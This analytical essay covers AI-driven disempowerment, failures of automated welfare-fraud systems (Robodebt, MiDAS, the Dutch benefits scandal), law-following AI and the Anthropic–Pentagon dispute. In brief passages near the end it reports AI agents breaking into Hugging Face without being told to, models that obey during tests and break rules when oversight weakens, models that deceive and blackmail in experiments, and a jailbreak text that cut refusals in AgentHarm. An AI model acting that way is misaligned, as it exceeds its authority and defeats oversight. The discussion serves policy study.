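People's living standards are a poor guide to their political power. Oman and Equatorial Guinea had similar resource income per person between 1995 and 2014, and both had autocratic rulers who came to power in the 1970s. Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, quoted in *The Intelligence Curse*, report that child mortality in Oman fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. Infant mortality in Equatorial Guinea was still 109. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) is therefore wrong to claim that most Omanis live in abject poverty. They benefited from the oil even though they could not choose their ruler.

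Eibl and Hertog think autocrats provide welfare when they fear a revolt. Drago and Laine doubt that the threat of revolt would protect people from a government with advanced AI, because the government could detect a revolt early and put it down with drones.

Hadshar describes how something similar could happen in the United States while elections continue. In this scenario, small groups inside the parties choose the candidates, with help from biased AI systems run by technology companies. Hardly anyone has a job, so candidates compete over who will pay voters more. People accept this because they are getting richer. A few oligarchs set foreign policy, decide what the country invests in, and shape what people believe.

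Part of this scenario fits poorly with American practice, because voters choose most party nominees in primaries. The companies would have to influence those voters or the candidates they hear about. Voters who can make politicians compete over payments also still have real power over the budget, and they could elect someone with a different foreign policy if such a candidate reached the ballot. In Hadshar's story, people lose control mainly because of the companies' hold over nominations and information, which job losses alone would not cause.

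But mass unemployment would make that hold harder to break. A worker who dislikes both candidates can join a union, strike, or donate part of her wages to a third candidate. Someone who lives entirely on state payments has fewer ways to object, and may not want to risk losing those payments by opposing a treaty.

### Power without a job

One reply is that voters would keep their legal power over taxation and property. Congress can tax an AI company's profits as easily as it taxes wages, and the Constitution doesn't make a citizen's right to vote depend on how much tax she pays. A majority that wanted a larger share of the income from AI could vote for it.

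A government would have to collect income from AI before it could rely on it. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) models an economy in which AI shifts income from workers to the owners of software, who may be abroad. If the owners can charge more as AI becomes essential, their surplus roughly doubles to a quarter of all output, and foreign owners end up with almost all the capital. These results depend on the model's assumptions. They are more worrying for a country that imports its AI than for the United States, where many of the leading companies are based and subject to US law.

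*Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* proposes taxing the use of AI soon, before governments lose their incentive to do so. But a government that depended on AI for its revenue would have a strong incentive to tax it. It might instead lose the incentive to spend the money on citizens, which is the harder problem, and a law that set only the tax would not solve it.

Pensioners are better evidence that people can influence government through their votes without supplying labour. They earn little taxable income from work, yet American politicians are afraid to cut Social Security, the federal pension. In 2005, George W. Bush had just been re-elected and his party controlled both houses of Congress, but he could not get a vote on his plan to move part of Social Security into private accounts. American women won a nationwide right to vote in 1920, when most of them did no paid work, although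 the economy depended on their unpaid work.

Hadshar's interviewer, Zershaaneh Qureshi, raises the case of retired and unemployed voters. Hadshar agrees that people have political power for reasons other than their economic value, but does not want to rely on a belief that many countries reject and that AI-written media might change. Today, workers support pensions partly because they expect to retire. If almost everyone lived on state payments, the money would come from a few companies whose owners would never expect to need the payments themselves.

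People could also own the machines. If each citizen held shares in AI companies, dividends could replace wages, and shareholders' votes might give the public some say in what the companies did. In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine want AI tools that keep people productive for as long as possible, so that many of them can acquire a stake before their labour loses its value. They expect ownership and setting goals to matter more than work in the long run. (Giving citizens guaranteed computing power is a related idea.)

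Ownership gives people less security than labour does, because a government can take shares but can't take a person's ability to work. Shares in a citizen's own name would be safer than a claim on a public fund, as long as courts enforced property rights against the government. Alaska, for example, pays residents a yearly dividend from a state fund built on oil revenue. In 2016 the governor cut the payment by about half, and the state's supreme court ruled the next year that residents had no automatic right to the full amount.

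Each of these replies depends on institutions that are already sound, and offers very little reassurance in a country without them. Voters can tax AI companies only if elections are fair and officials collect the taxes owed. Pensioners have influence because politicians who anger them lose their seats, and shareholders need independent courts. The oil studies suggest that a country with such institutions has a good chance of keeping them, at least at the levels of dependence observed so far.

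In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) makes an objection that relies less on institutions. He argues that stories of gradual disempowerment show a society sliding towards disaster without meaningful opposition, whereas real societies interpret what is happening to them and fight over it. People may organise against AI because of harms they expect, long before those harms occur. This criticism is fair, and it makes a quiet, uninterrupted decline less likely. But opposition needs some means of applying pressure, and strikes lose their force as automation advances. Workers have the best chance of winning a lasting share of the income from AI, and a say in how the government spends it, while employers and the treasury still need them.

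## What has automated administration done to people's rights so far?

People who live on state payments have little power to resist the government that pays them. In the 2010s, governments in Australia, Michigan and the Netherlands partly automated the search for people they had overpaid, and each wrongly pursued tens of thousands of people. All three had elections, courts and a free press, so these cases are good evidence of how well those protections work against automated decisions.

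### Australia's Robodebt

From July 2015 to November 2019, Australia used a system that became known as Robodebt to decide whether people had been overpaid benefits. The amount a person could claim depended on her income in each fortnight, which she had to report. According to Justice Bernard Murphy's judgment in the Federal Court of Australia case *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), the system took the income that the tax office had on record for a longer period, spread it evenly over the fortnights, and compared the result with what the person had reported.

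Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, loses her job, and correctly reports no income while she claims benefits for the other half. She has earned A$26,000 for the year, an average of A$1,000 a fortnight. The system would count A$1,000 as undeclared income in each of the 13 fortnights when she was out of work.

It then sent her a letter asking her to confirm or correct her income. If she couldn't produce enough payslips or bank statements, sometimes from years earlier, it treated the average as her actual income and calculated a debt. The government could take the money from her later benefits, her tax refund or her bank account. Felicity de Somerville, a mother in Melbourne, lost A$11,500 from her account without warning in 2017, according to Michael West Media's *‘Grossly disappointing’: robodebt victim’s despair* (2026).

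The government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. One mother told the court that her son killed himself after receiving a demand for money she says he did not owe.

In late 2014, lawyers in the social services department advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law. According to findings quoted in the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026), the proposal that went to Cabinet the next year did not mention averaging and falsely said that the way officials assessed income would not change. By the end of May 2017, the tribunal that reviews government decisions had rejected averaging in about 29 cases. The government kept using it and did not appeal to a court, which could have settled the question for everyone. It did not give in until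 November 2019, when Deanna Amato brought a test case.

A class action led to a settlement of A$112 million in 2021. At the time, Murphy saw little evidence that officials had known the scheme was unlawful, and thought a blunder more likely than a conspiracy. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* notes that the party that won the 2022 election had promised a royal commission. The commission published thousands of documents that the claimants' lawyers had never seen. The claimants used these to allege that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had not cared whether it was, and the government agreed to pay up to A$548.5 million more. The court approved this agreement in June 2026 and expects the last payments in July 2028, thirteen years after the scheme began.

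In March 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC 2026) found that two officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. One had misled colleagues preparing the Cabinet submission, and the other had misled the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against the government. The commission cleared four other people and referred nobody for prosecution.

### Michigan's MiDAS

In October 2013, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) began deciding whether people had obtained unemployment benefits by fraud. *Cahoo et al v. SAS Analytics Inc. et al* (2020), from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, described it as "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence". It followed "logic trees", which are fixed sequences of rules. When a claim did not match an employer's records, the system sent the claimant a questionnaire and gave her 10 or 14 days to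 answer. If she did not reply, it determined that she had lied deliberately. Some multiple-choice answers led to the same determination even if she had said that she did not mean to give false information. The program could not judge intent, which is what separates fraud from a mistake.

The penalty could be four times the overpayment. Patti Jo Cahoo had stopped claiming almost two years before MiDAS found against her, and she had been deleting the agency's emails. The agency demanded that she repay $7,095 in benefits and pay a $28,380 penalty. Kristen Mendyk had misreported her wages, which she says was a mistake, and the questionnaires went to an address she had left. The agency took almost $6,000 from her tax refunds and wages. It was still collecting in July 2016, eleven months after it had switched off automatic fraud findings.

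The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) flagged 53,633 cases as fraud in less than two years, and the state found that 93 percent of the cases it first reviewed were wrong, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate* reports that at least 20,000 residents were falsely accused.

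The agency then turned to about 28,000 cases that had involved its staff. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) reports that by May 2017 the agency had reviewed 14,454 of these and overturned 47.5 percent. In 72 percent of the reversals, the original decision had averaged a person's wages over a quarter, nearly the same mistake as in Robodebt. Human involvement may have reduced errors, but it gave people little protection, because the staff applied the same logic trees and the process was still wrong almost half the time.

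A consulting firm, CSG, had advised Michigan to change a culture in which staff hesitated to find fraud because the punishment seemed too harsh. That hesitation was one of Fisher's implicit guardrails, and the new system, MiDAS, was partly meant to remove it. CSG also advised that an examiner review each decision MiDAS recommended, but the agency let the system decide many cases alone.

Local television reporters exposed the problem first. FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016) describes the station's year of reports on innocent people accused of fraud and a subsequent state audit that criticised the agency's notices. The *Detroit Free Press* used a public records request to show that MiDAS lacked some of the information it needed because of a fault in importing data. A lawsuit led the state to suspend collection and review old cases,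 and the legislature later banned fraud findings based only on discrepancies identified by a computer. The automatic findings lasted 22 months. The state did not agree to a $20 million settlement with victims in another case until 2022.

### The Dutch childcare benefits

The Dutch tax authority paid parents a childcare benefit in advance and checked their claims later. From 2013 it used a self-learning model to score applications for the risk of error or fraud. Officials examined the applications with the highest scores and decided what to do about the applicants. The score depended partly on whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen, and the country's data protection authority ruled in 2020 that this was unlawful discrimination.

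The officials' own rule made the damage much worse. A parent who could not prove she had paid her full share of the costs had to return the whole year's benefit, so a few hundred euros of missing receipts could create a debt of €10,000. Officials also labelled many parents as deliberate or grossly negligent offenders, which denied them an affordable repayment plan. In 2014 the authority stopped payments to about 300 families because they used the same childminding agency in Eindhoven, without evidence against each family.

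The government has since recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims. Many lost their homes or went deeply into debt.

Eva González Pérez, a lawyer for some of the Eindhoven parents, spent years gathering evidence. Two members of parliament, Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten, kept demanding documents, and journalists at *Trouw* and RTL Nieuws published what they found. Omtzigt belonged to a governing party, so he is an exception to the rule that legislators protect their own side. Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the tax authority, wrote in a 2017 memo that it had acted wrongly in Eindhoven and should compensate the parents. Her superiors ignored the memo, and the public did not learn of it until 2020.

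The highest Dutch administrative court upheld the all-or-nothing rule for years, until October 2019. *Unprecedented Injustice*, a parliamentary inquiry's report from December 2020, found that the state had violated basic principles of the rule of law, and blamed the courts and parliament as well as the tax authority. The government resigned in January 2021, but the prime minister's party came first again in the March election. The state offered each victim at least €30,000 and was still working through claims in 2025.

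### Rights that existed on paper

Under American law, a government must follow a fair procedure, called due process, before it takes away a person's liberty or property. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court required a hearing before officials stop someone's welfare payments. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), it told courts to weigh three things: what the person stands to lose, how likely the procedure is to produce a mistake (and how much extra safeguards would help), and what those safeguards would cost the government.

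People need to be told what they are accused of while they still have time to answer. Michigan's unemployment agency sent questionnaires that did not explain why it suspected fraud. It later sent each person two different notices with the same title and form number, and neither explained why the agency thought the person had acted deliberately.

Normally, someone who says another person owes them money has to prove it. Robodebt reversed this burden by treating an estimate as proof of a debt unless the welfare recipient could refute it. People who owed nothing could be left with a debt because they couldn't get the records they needed from an employer that had closed down or a bank that charged for old statements.

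Someone accused also needs to reach a person who can look at the facts and change the outcome. According to the summary of the Sixth Circuit's *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics Inc* (2019), the claimants alleged that no human took part in MiDAS's fraud findings. Dutch parents could reach officials, but the officials who examined applications the model had flagged as risky didn't know why it had flagged them. Some parents who asked for their files received mostly blacked-out pages.

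Michigan's claimants had five stages of appeal, from the agency itself up to the state courts, according to the same appeals court's 2023 ruling in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (reproduced by FindLaw). Those appeals offer little protection to someone who learns of the accusation only after the 30-day deadline has passed. In 2019 the court had said that any reasonable official would have known it was unlawful to take people's property in the way the plaintiffs alleged. By 2023 only four plaintiffs remained in the appeal, and the evidence showed that the agency had sent each of them notices before it took any money. The court therefore granted two supervisors immunity from the suit, without deciding whether the notices met the constitutional standard.

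Successful appeals did little to stop these systems, because an appeal normally corrects only one decision. Australians who won at the tribunal no longer owed their debts, but the formula kept producing debts for other people. The test case, class actions and audits worked better because they challenged the method. A Dutch court also ruled against a method in February 2020, when it stopped SyRI, a separate system for detecting welfare fraud, partly because the government would not disclose how the system assessed risk.

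The preface to the royal commission's report, quoted in APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), names four official watchdogs that failed to hinder Robodebt at all, including the Ombudsman and the tribunal. They could make recommendations and rule on cases, but they could not stop the scheme. The Ombudsman also relied on information from officials, one of whom was lying. The lawyers who objected inside the Australian and Dutch governments could likewise warn their superiors but did not control a step that the schemes needed, unlike the colonel who controlled Seoul's airspace.

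### Surveillance without those correctives

China has no competitive national elections or independent courts, and it heavily censors the press. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman studied what AI does for such a government. They combined news records of 9,267 episodes of unrest between 2014 and 2020 with almost three million government contracts. They found that local police bought more facial-recognition AI in the quarter after unrest in their area.

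It is harder to tell whether these purchases reduced later unrest. The police bought facial recognition where people were already protesting, so comparing areas with more and less of it would be misleading. The researchers instead used the weather, which affects how likely people are to protest and which the police can't control. Protest-friendly weather led to less unrest in areas that had already bought a lot of facial recognition than it did elsewhere.

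In the two years after winning a police contract, the companies produced about 49 percent more software than before, including products for ordinary customers. The government's demand for political control therefore helped pay for better AI.

The weather method accounts well for the fact that areas with more unrest buy more cameras. It is less able to rule out that the same areas also strengthened their police in other ways, and the news records may miss protests that the authorities concealed. Still, this is the best evidence that AI already helps an autocracy stay in power. Crowds used to protect their members because the police could not identify everyone, and facial recognition removes some of that protection without requiring more officers.

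### From logic trees to language models

Robodebt used simple arithmetic, and MiDAS followed rules that a person could have read in an afternoon. Current AI can read payslips and letters and would probably detect that someone had worked for only half the year, so some of the worst mistakes of the 2010s would now be easy to avoid.

But much of the harm came from what officials told the systems to do. They instructed MiDAS to treat a failure to respond as guilt, and a better understanding of English would not have changed that. A government that wants savings can give the same instruction to a better system. In *Are We Ready to Be Governed by Artificial Intelligence?* (Schneier on Security), Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders describe a new programme in Medicare, the federal health insurance for older and disabled Americans. It pays companies to use AI to find and refuse treatment they judge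 wasteful. The programme began in six states in January 2026, and a clinician must review each refusal. This is better than MiDAS, but the clinician works for the company, which earns more when patients receive less treatment.

Newer AI could also make errors harder to correct. Robodebt made the same mistake about everyone, so one test case could expose it. A language model might misread each file in a different way, and each person would have to prove the error in her own case. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that departments publish their business rules and algorithms so that independent experts can examine them. Publication would have exposed Robodebt's averaging formula, but it would reveal much less about a language model, because nobody can tell from its code why it made a particular decision.

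Immigration offices have started to use AI models. Britain's Home Office tested one that summarises asylum interviews, and reported in 2025 that it saved officials 23 minutes per case. The Home Office removed 9 percent of the summaries from the trial because they were inaccurate or lacked references to the interview. An official who reads only the summary can't tell whether it is accurate, and a mistake could send a refugee back to the country she fled.

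American police use a product called Draft One to write reports from their body camera audio. It was designed not to keep its first draft, which makes it hard for a defence lawyer to find out which words came from the officer. A California law that took effect in January 2026 requires police to say when AI wrote a report and to keep the first draft.

Few courts have yet ruled on government uses of generative AI. In November 2025 Sara Ellis, a federal judge in Chicago, noted that an immigration agent had given ChatGPT a short description and some images and asked it to write an account of an encounter in which officers had used force. She wrote that this weakened the credibility of the agents' reports. An appeals court had already suspended her order limiting the agents' use of force, but her observation is still a useful warning, because a report that an agent did not really write is poor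 evidence of what he saw.

In 2024, Nevada approved a system that drafts decisions on unemployment appeals from hearing transcripts, with a person reviewing each draft. Officials hoped it would cut hours of work to five minutes in some cases. Faster appeals would help people who can't pay their rent while they wait, but an appeal is where a claimant most needs someone to consider her case afresh.

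### Where automation has helped

Michigan has also used automation to clear the criminal records of people who qualify. Previously, people had to apply, and a 2020 study by J.J. Prescott and Sonja Starr found that only 6.5 percent of those eligible succeeded within five years. In April 2023 the state began clearing eligible convictions automatically, and more than a million people benefited almost immediately. People no longer lost out by doing nothing, as they had under MiDAS.

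Automated systems can also leave better records of how a decision was made than people do, since a caseworker's prejudice isn't written down. In MiDAS, the word "batch" beside a step meant that the computer had performed it, so lawyers could contradict the agency's claim that an examiner had decided Mendyk's case.

Consistency can also make a mistake easier to repair. Before American states ask people to send in forms to renew Medicaid, the health insurance for people with low incomes, they must check their own data to see whether each person still qualifies. In August 2023 federal officials warned that some states' systems were checking whole families instead of individuals, so eligible children were losing their insurance. About 30 states had this fault. Within weeks the government announced that almost 500,000 people would get their coverage back without having to appeal.

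## Can government AI be made to obey the law before its superiors?

American law sometimes requires a subordinate to disobey. In 1799, during an undeclared naval war with France, Congress allowed the navy to seize American ships sailing to French ports. President John Adams's navy secretary told captains to seize ships coming from French ports as well. Captain George Little followed these instructions and captured the *Flying Fish*, a Danish ship that had just left a French port. In *Little v. Barreme* (1804), the Supreme Court made him pay damages, because a president's instructions could not make an illegal seizure legal.

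Soldiers today have a narrower duty. Military law presumes that an order is lawful, so a soldier who refuses one risks punishment if a court disagrees with him. The presumption doesn't cover plainly criminal orders. Lieutenant William Calley said he had only followed orders at My Lai, but a military appeals court upheld his murder conviction in 1973 because anyone of ordinary sense would have known that an order to kill unarmed civilians was unlawful. For civilian employees, a federal statute forbids agencies to punish them for refusing an order that would require them to break the law.

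None of these rules applies to software.

### Giving machines a duty to refuse

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes a similar duty for AI agents, which it defines as systems that can do computer-based tasks as well as human experts. Law-following AI is designed to refuse illegal instructions, whoever gives them. An agent working for the government would be loyal to its superiors only within the law, and would refuse orders that violate core parts of constitutional and criminal law.

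Earlier scholars imagined translating statutes into computer code, which works for an income limit but not for a phrase like "unreasonable searches". O'Keefe and colleagues argue that translation is no longer necessary because current models can read and reason about laws in ordinary language. They would also place legal duties directly on the AI agent without giving it a person's rights. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, finds precedents for this, including in Spanish law. She thinks the legal part of the proposal is workable but is more doubtful about the technical part.

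In *Rapid fire governance*, Fisher proposes a stricter rule. It would make it unconstitutional to build AI of human ability or above that does not respect the Constitution and the courts' interpretation of it, or for the government to use such AI. This would presumably take a constitutional amendment, which three-quarters of the states must approve. His rule also covers less law. A system that checked only the Constitution might have accepted Captain Little's instructions, which went beyond what a statute authorized. But Fisher does specify an important detail, which is that the courts' interpretation counts.

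In *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) want the government to verify, before giving AI agents any power, that they will obey the law even when someone instructs them not to. Verifying this is hard because a single order can raise several legal questions.

### One order, step by step

Suppose a federal agency uses an AI system to plan arrests. The system identifies people from camera footage, assigns officers and fills in the detention forms. Protesters have spent a week in the square outside a federal building. A protest group sues, and a district judge issues an injunction that forbids the agency to detain any member of the group there without evidence that that member committed a crime. The next day the head of the agency orders the system to detain all 400 people in the square. His lawyers have approved the order in a memo, arguing that the judge was wrong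 and that a new emergency proclamation overrides her injunction anyway.

The system first has to identify the governing law, which includes the Fourth Amendment, the statute that gives the agency its power to arrest, the proclamation and the injunction, and determine which of these outranks the others. An injunction binds the government until a court suspends or reverses it, even if the judge made a mistake. The Supreme Court applied this rule in *Walker v. City of Birmingham* (1967), when it upheld the convictions of Martin Luther King and others who had marched in defiance of an injunction without first challenging it in court. So the agency's lawyers can appeal, but they can't cancel the injunction with a memo. The system can take the injunction into account only if it has access to it, and the agency may control which documents it receives.

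Next, the system estimates whether each detention would be legal. In *Trump v. CASA* (2025), the Supreme Court held that injunctions should generally protect only the people who sued, so this one may not cover everybody in the square. The others still have the Fourth Amendment, under which officers need good reason to think that a particular person committed a crime. The estimates might look like this (the numbers are only illustrative):

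| People in the square | Number | Chance that detaining them is illegal | Response |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Members of the group, no evidence of a crime | 150 | 98% | Refuse |
| Others, no evidence of a crime | 200 | 90% | Refuse |
| People who blocked a driveway | 30 | 30% | Delay and ask a judge |
| People filmed throwing bottles | 20 | 3% | Proceed |

The amount of doubt that should stop the system depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. William Blackstone, an English jurist whom the founders read closely, wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If an illegal detention is likewise ten times as bad as a missed lawful one, and p is the chance that a detention is illegal, then refusing is better whenever 10p is greater than 1 − p, which means whenever p is above 1/11, or about 9 percent. If the two mistakes were equally bad, the threshold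 would be 50 percent, and the system would detain the people who blocked the driveway.

Their freedom therefore depends on a ratio that no statute sets. Whoever chooses the ratio makes a political decision, and could change it without amending the law. A delay makes the choice less stark, because the agency can identify these 30 people from the footage, ask a judge for warrants and arrest them the next day if the judge agrees.

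The agency head could avoid the procedure by splitting up the order. He might ask one system to list everyone in the square, a second to book buses, and a third to print forms. Each request looks harmless by itself. A law-following system would have to ask what a task is for and stop if nobody would tell it, as Colonel Kim did when the helicopter crews wanted to enter Seoul's airspace. Asking would slow the system's ordinary work, so an agency would be tempted to disable this requirement.

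### What the developers have written down

The United States does not yet require government AI to refuse illegal orders, so the most detailed rules are those that AI companies write for their own models. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values that Anthropic wants its Claude models to have and is used in their training. One passage, quoted in the California Law Review's *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, compares Claude to a soldier who might "refuse to fire on peaceful protesters". By the same passage, Claude should not help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks.

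To judge legitimacy, Claude is supposed to consider whether someone gains or uses power by a fair process, is accountable to courts, elections and the press, and acts openly. An absolute ban applies only to helping with attempts to seize extreme and illegitimate control over society. The order to clear the square probably wouldn't count as such an attempt, so Claude would have to use its judgement. Claude is also supposed to support checks and balances even when the law doesn't require them, which goes further than law-following AI.

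The late 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* is closer to law-following AI. It forbids the company's models to take illegal actions, and neither businesses nor users can override this rule. OpenAI also rules out using its models for persecution or mass surveillance, or to erode participation in civic life. Neither company explains in detail what a model should do when a government's lawyers and a judge disagree.

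Both companies also tell their models not to report wrongdoing to outsiders on their own initiative. Anthropic thinks Claude's judgement isn't good enough yet, and OpenAI doesn't want its models to act as law enforcers. This restriction is reasonable, since a model with millions of users would make many false accusations even if it were rarely wrong. But among human staff, disclosure has restrained power more reliably than refusal. An AI that refused to clear the square and told nobody else would leave the agency head free to try another system.

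These rules may not cover the models that governments use. Anthropic applies its constitution to its general-access models and says some specialised ones don't fully fit it. The Integrity Institute's *Examining Constitutional AI* points out that the constitution is a training tool and not a source of legal liability, so if Claude helped detain the protesters, they could not sue Anthropic for breaking it.

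### Do models refuse?

The best-known public tests cover ordinary crime and petty cheating, not government orders. In *AgentHarm* (2025), Maksym Andriushchenko and colleagues gave AI agents 110 harmful tasks, such as fraud and cybercrime, along with the tools to carry them out. OpenAI's GPT-4o refused about half of them. When the researchers added a standard text designed to defeat the model's safeguards, GPT-4o refused only about 14 percent.

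In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025), Nils Köbis and colleagues had AI models and people report die rolls for someone who earned more from higher numbers and sometimes told them to cheat. The models followed fully dishonest instructions much more often than people did. A warning against cheating worked best when it was specific to the task and came in the user's own instructions, so it is little help when the user wants to cheat.

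GPT-4o is an old model, and newer ones may well refuse more often. But in the square, a real official with a legal memo would make the request, and a model that is good at spotting criminals might still trust him. A useful test would give models the same order with and without the injunction, and with and without the memo, and count how often they refused. It would also include lawful orders, because otherwise a model that refused everything would pass.

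A government agent must also not break the law on its own initiative. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face did so without being told to. This failure differs from obeying an illegal order, but it is just as serious for law-following AI, because an agent that exceeds its own authority to finish a task is poorly suited to enforcing the limits on anyone else's.

Hernandez Delgado worries about "performative compliance", in which agents obey the law during a test and break it when oversight weakens. She cites experiments in which capable models deceived and blackmailed people without being told to do harm. If she is right, even very good test results would not prove that a model will refuse illegal orders in real use, so governments would have to keep checking it after they deploy it.

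### Anthropic and the Pentagon

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude since 2024, on terms that ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but in 2026 refused to drop these two, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

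Anthropic argued that Claude was not reliable enough to kill people without human supervision. It also argued that AI makes surveillance possible "in ways that existing law was not written to address". For example, agencies can buy records of people's movements from data brokers, and AI could use them to compile a file on everyone rather than the few people human analysts could study.

The Pentagon replied that these decisions belong to the military and the elected president who commands it. Its head, Pete Hegseth, told Anthropic that other suppliers "would never hold any veto power" over his department. Under Secretary Emil Michael said Anthropic had expected officials to call it for permission whenever they needed an exception, which a commander under attack could hardly do. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government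 and decline its business, but objects to a supplier of critical technology keeping control over its lawful military uses.

The Pentagon's argument is stronger for weapons than for surveillance. Elected governments decide how much risk to accept with every new weapon, and a manufacturer that knows its product is unreliable can warn them or decline to sell. Domestic surveillance, however, targets the voters who are supposed to control the government. They can't easily vote against a programme they don't know about, so it is harder to say they have consented to it.

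On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. He said that otherwise he would either label the company a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without restrictions. On 27 February Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. Hegseth then issued formal designations under two statutes, and Anthropic challenged them in separate courts.

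In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August, holding that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism and had denied it a chance to respond first. The statute in her case covers the risk that "an adversary" will sabotage a system, and she found no evidence that Anthropic would. The company could not see the Pentagon's prompts, and could not change or shut down a model after delivering it. Its two restrictions existed only in the contract, and it had no technical means of enforcing them. On 4 March, the day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Anthropic's chief executive about a new contract and wrote that "we are very close here", which is hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage.

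The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, reached the opposite result under the other statute on 25 September. As National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026) explains, this law covers the risk that "any person" will sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for a 2–1 majority that training Claude not to perform certain tasks counts as manipulating it, whatever the company's motive. He also found that the Pentagon had acted because of the contract dispute, not because of Anthropic's public statements. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, warning that the government could now apply the label to any contractor that enforced lawful restrictions in good faith.

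Both rulings can apply at once. The California order still blocks the wider measures (Mondaq, *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, 2026), while the Pentagon may keep Claude out of its own contracts. In October Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Morse expects the court to agree to a rehearing, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). The court had not announced a decision when he wrote on 20 November.

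The D.C. ruling could make law-following AI harder to sell to the government. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), Katsas wrote that the Pentagon reasonably feared losing functions that it "deems contractually authorized and necessary". A model trained to refuse illegal orders would sometimes refuse tasks that the Pentagon deemed authorised, because officials and their lawyers make mistakes about the law. Read literally, the ruling would let the department exclude the model for those refusals. The judges did not consider such a case, and a court might hesitate to treat obedience to the law as a defect. But a company that wanted government contracts would still have a reason not to train its models to refuse illegal orders.

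The phrase "all lawful uses" makes the Pentagon's and Anthropic's positions sound closer to law-following AI than they are. A law-following system could operate with that phrase as its only limit, but it would check whether each order was lawful, whereas the Pentagon wants to decide that itself. Anthropic wanted to forbid some uses that the law may allow. If a company can do that, unelected executives can stop an elected government from carrying out a policy that voters chose.

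Congress could resolve much of this by writing the limits into law. Pentagon policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but a secretary of defence can change that policy. If a statute set the same limit, an AI that refused to break it would be enforcing a decision made by elected representatives, and the Pentagon could not fairly call the refusal a technology company's veto.

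### Tyranny with the law on its side

A law-following AI would have been dangerous in 1850. The Fugitive Slave Act of that year required federal officers to capture people who had escaped from slavery, denied those people a jury trial and the right to testify, and punished anyone who helped them. The Supreme Court upheld the act in 1859. Some northern officials and juries protected people by refusing to enforce it, whereas AI systems that put the law first would have enforced it and caught more of those who had escaped.

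Anthropic's broader standard might have done better, since Claude's support for checks on power does not depend on the law. But there seems to be no way to let a company tell its models to defy unjust laws without the risk that it will also tell them to defy good ones. The argument for limiting government AI to the law is that citizens can at least read the law and vote to change it.

That limit would also be more useful against some rulers than others. Yoon's soldiers had orders to stop a vote that South Korea's constitution guaranteed, and a law-following AI with access to the text should have refused. The president Rozenshtein describes stretches emergency statutes and prosecutes critics for violations they really committed, so the AI would have little to refuse. A ruler who needed new powers would still have to get them from Congress, which takes time and happens in public.

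The law is also often unclear. When Trump fired the two FTC commissioners, *Humphrey's Executor* still protected them. An AI that refused to process the dismissals would have had the better reading of the law at the time, but the Supreme Court later sided with the president. Courts rarely reconsider a precedent until somebody acts against it, so AI that always refused to violate precedent could keep the law from changing. A sensible rule would let AI carry out legally doubtful orders more readily when a court can undo the harm, for example by restoring a commissioner's job and salary. It would be stricter about an order to jail a protester for a week, because a court can't restore the lost time.

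### Who controls the refusal

In February 2025 Trump signed an executive order that has the president and the attorney general provide "authoritative interpretations of law" for the executive branch. An AI built to follow the law as the executive branch interprets it would accept the lawyers' memo and detain all 400 people. Government lawyers have approved terrible things before, as in 2002, when the Justice Department advised that interrogators could use methods most people would call torture. It withdrew the memo only two years later. Fisher's instruction to follow the courts' interpretation is therefore essential, though it helps only when a court has ruled in time.

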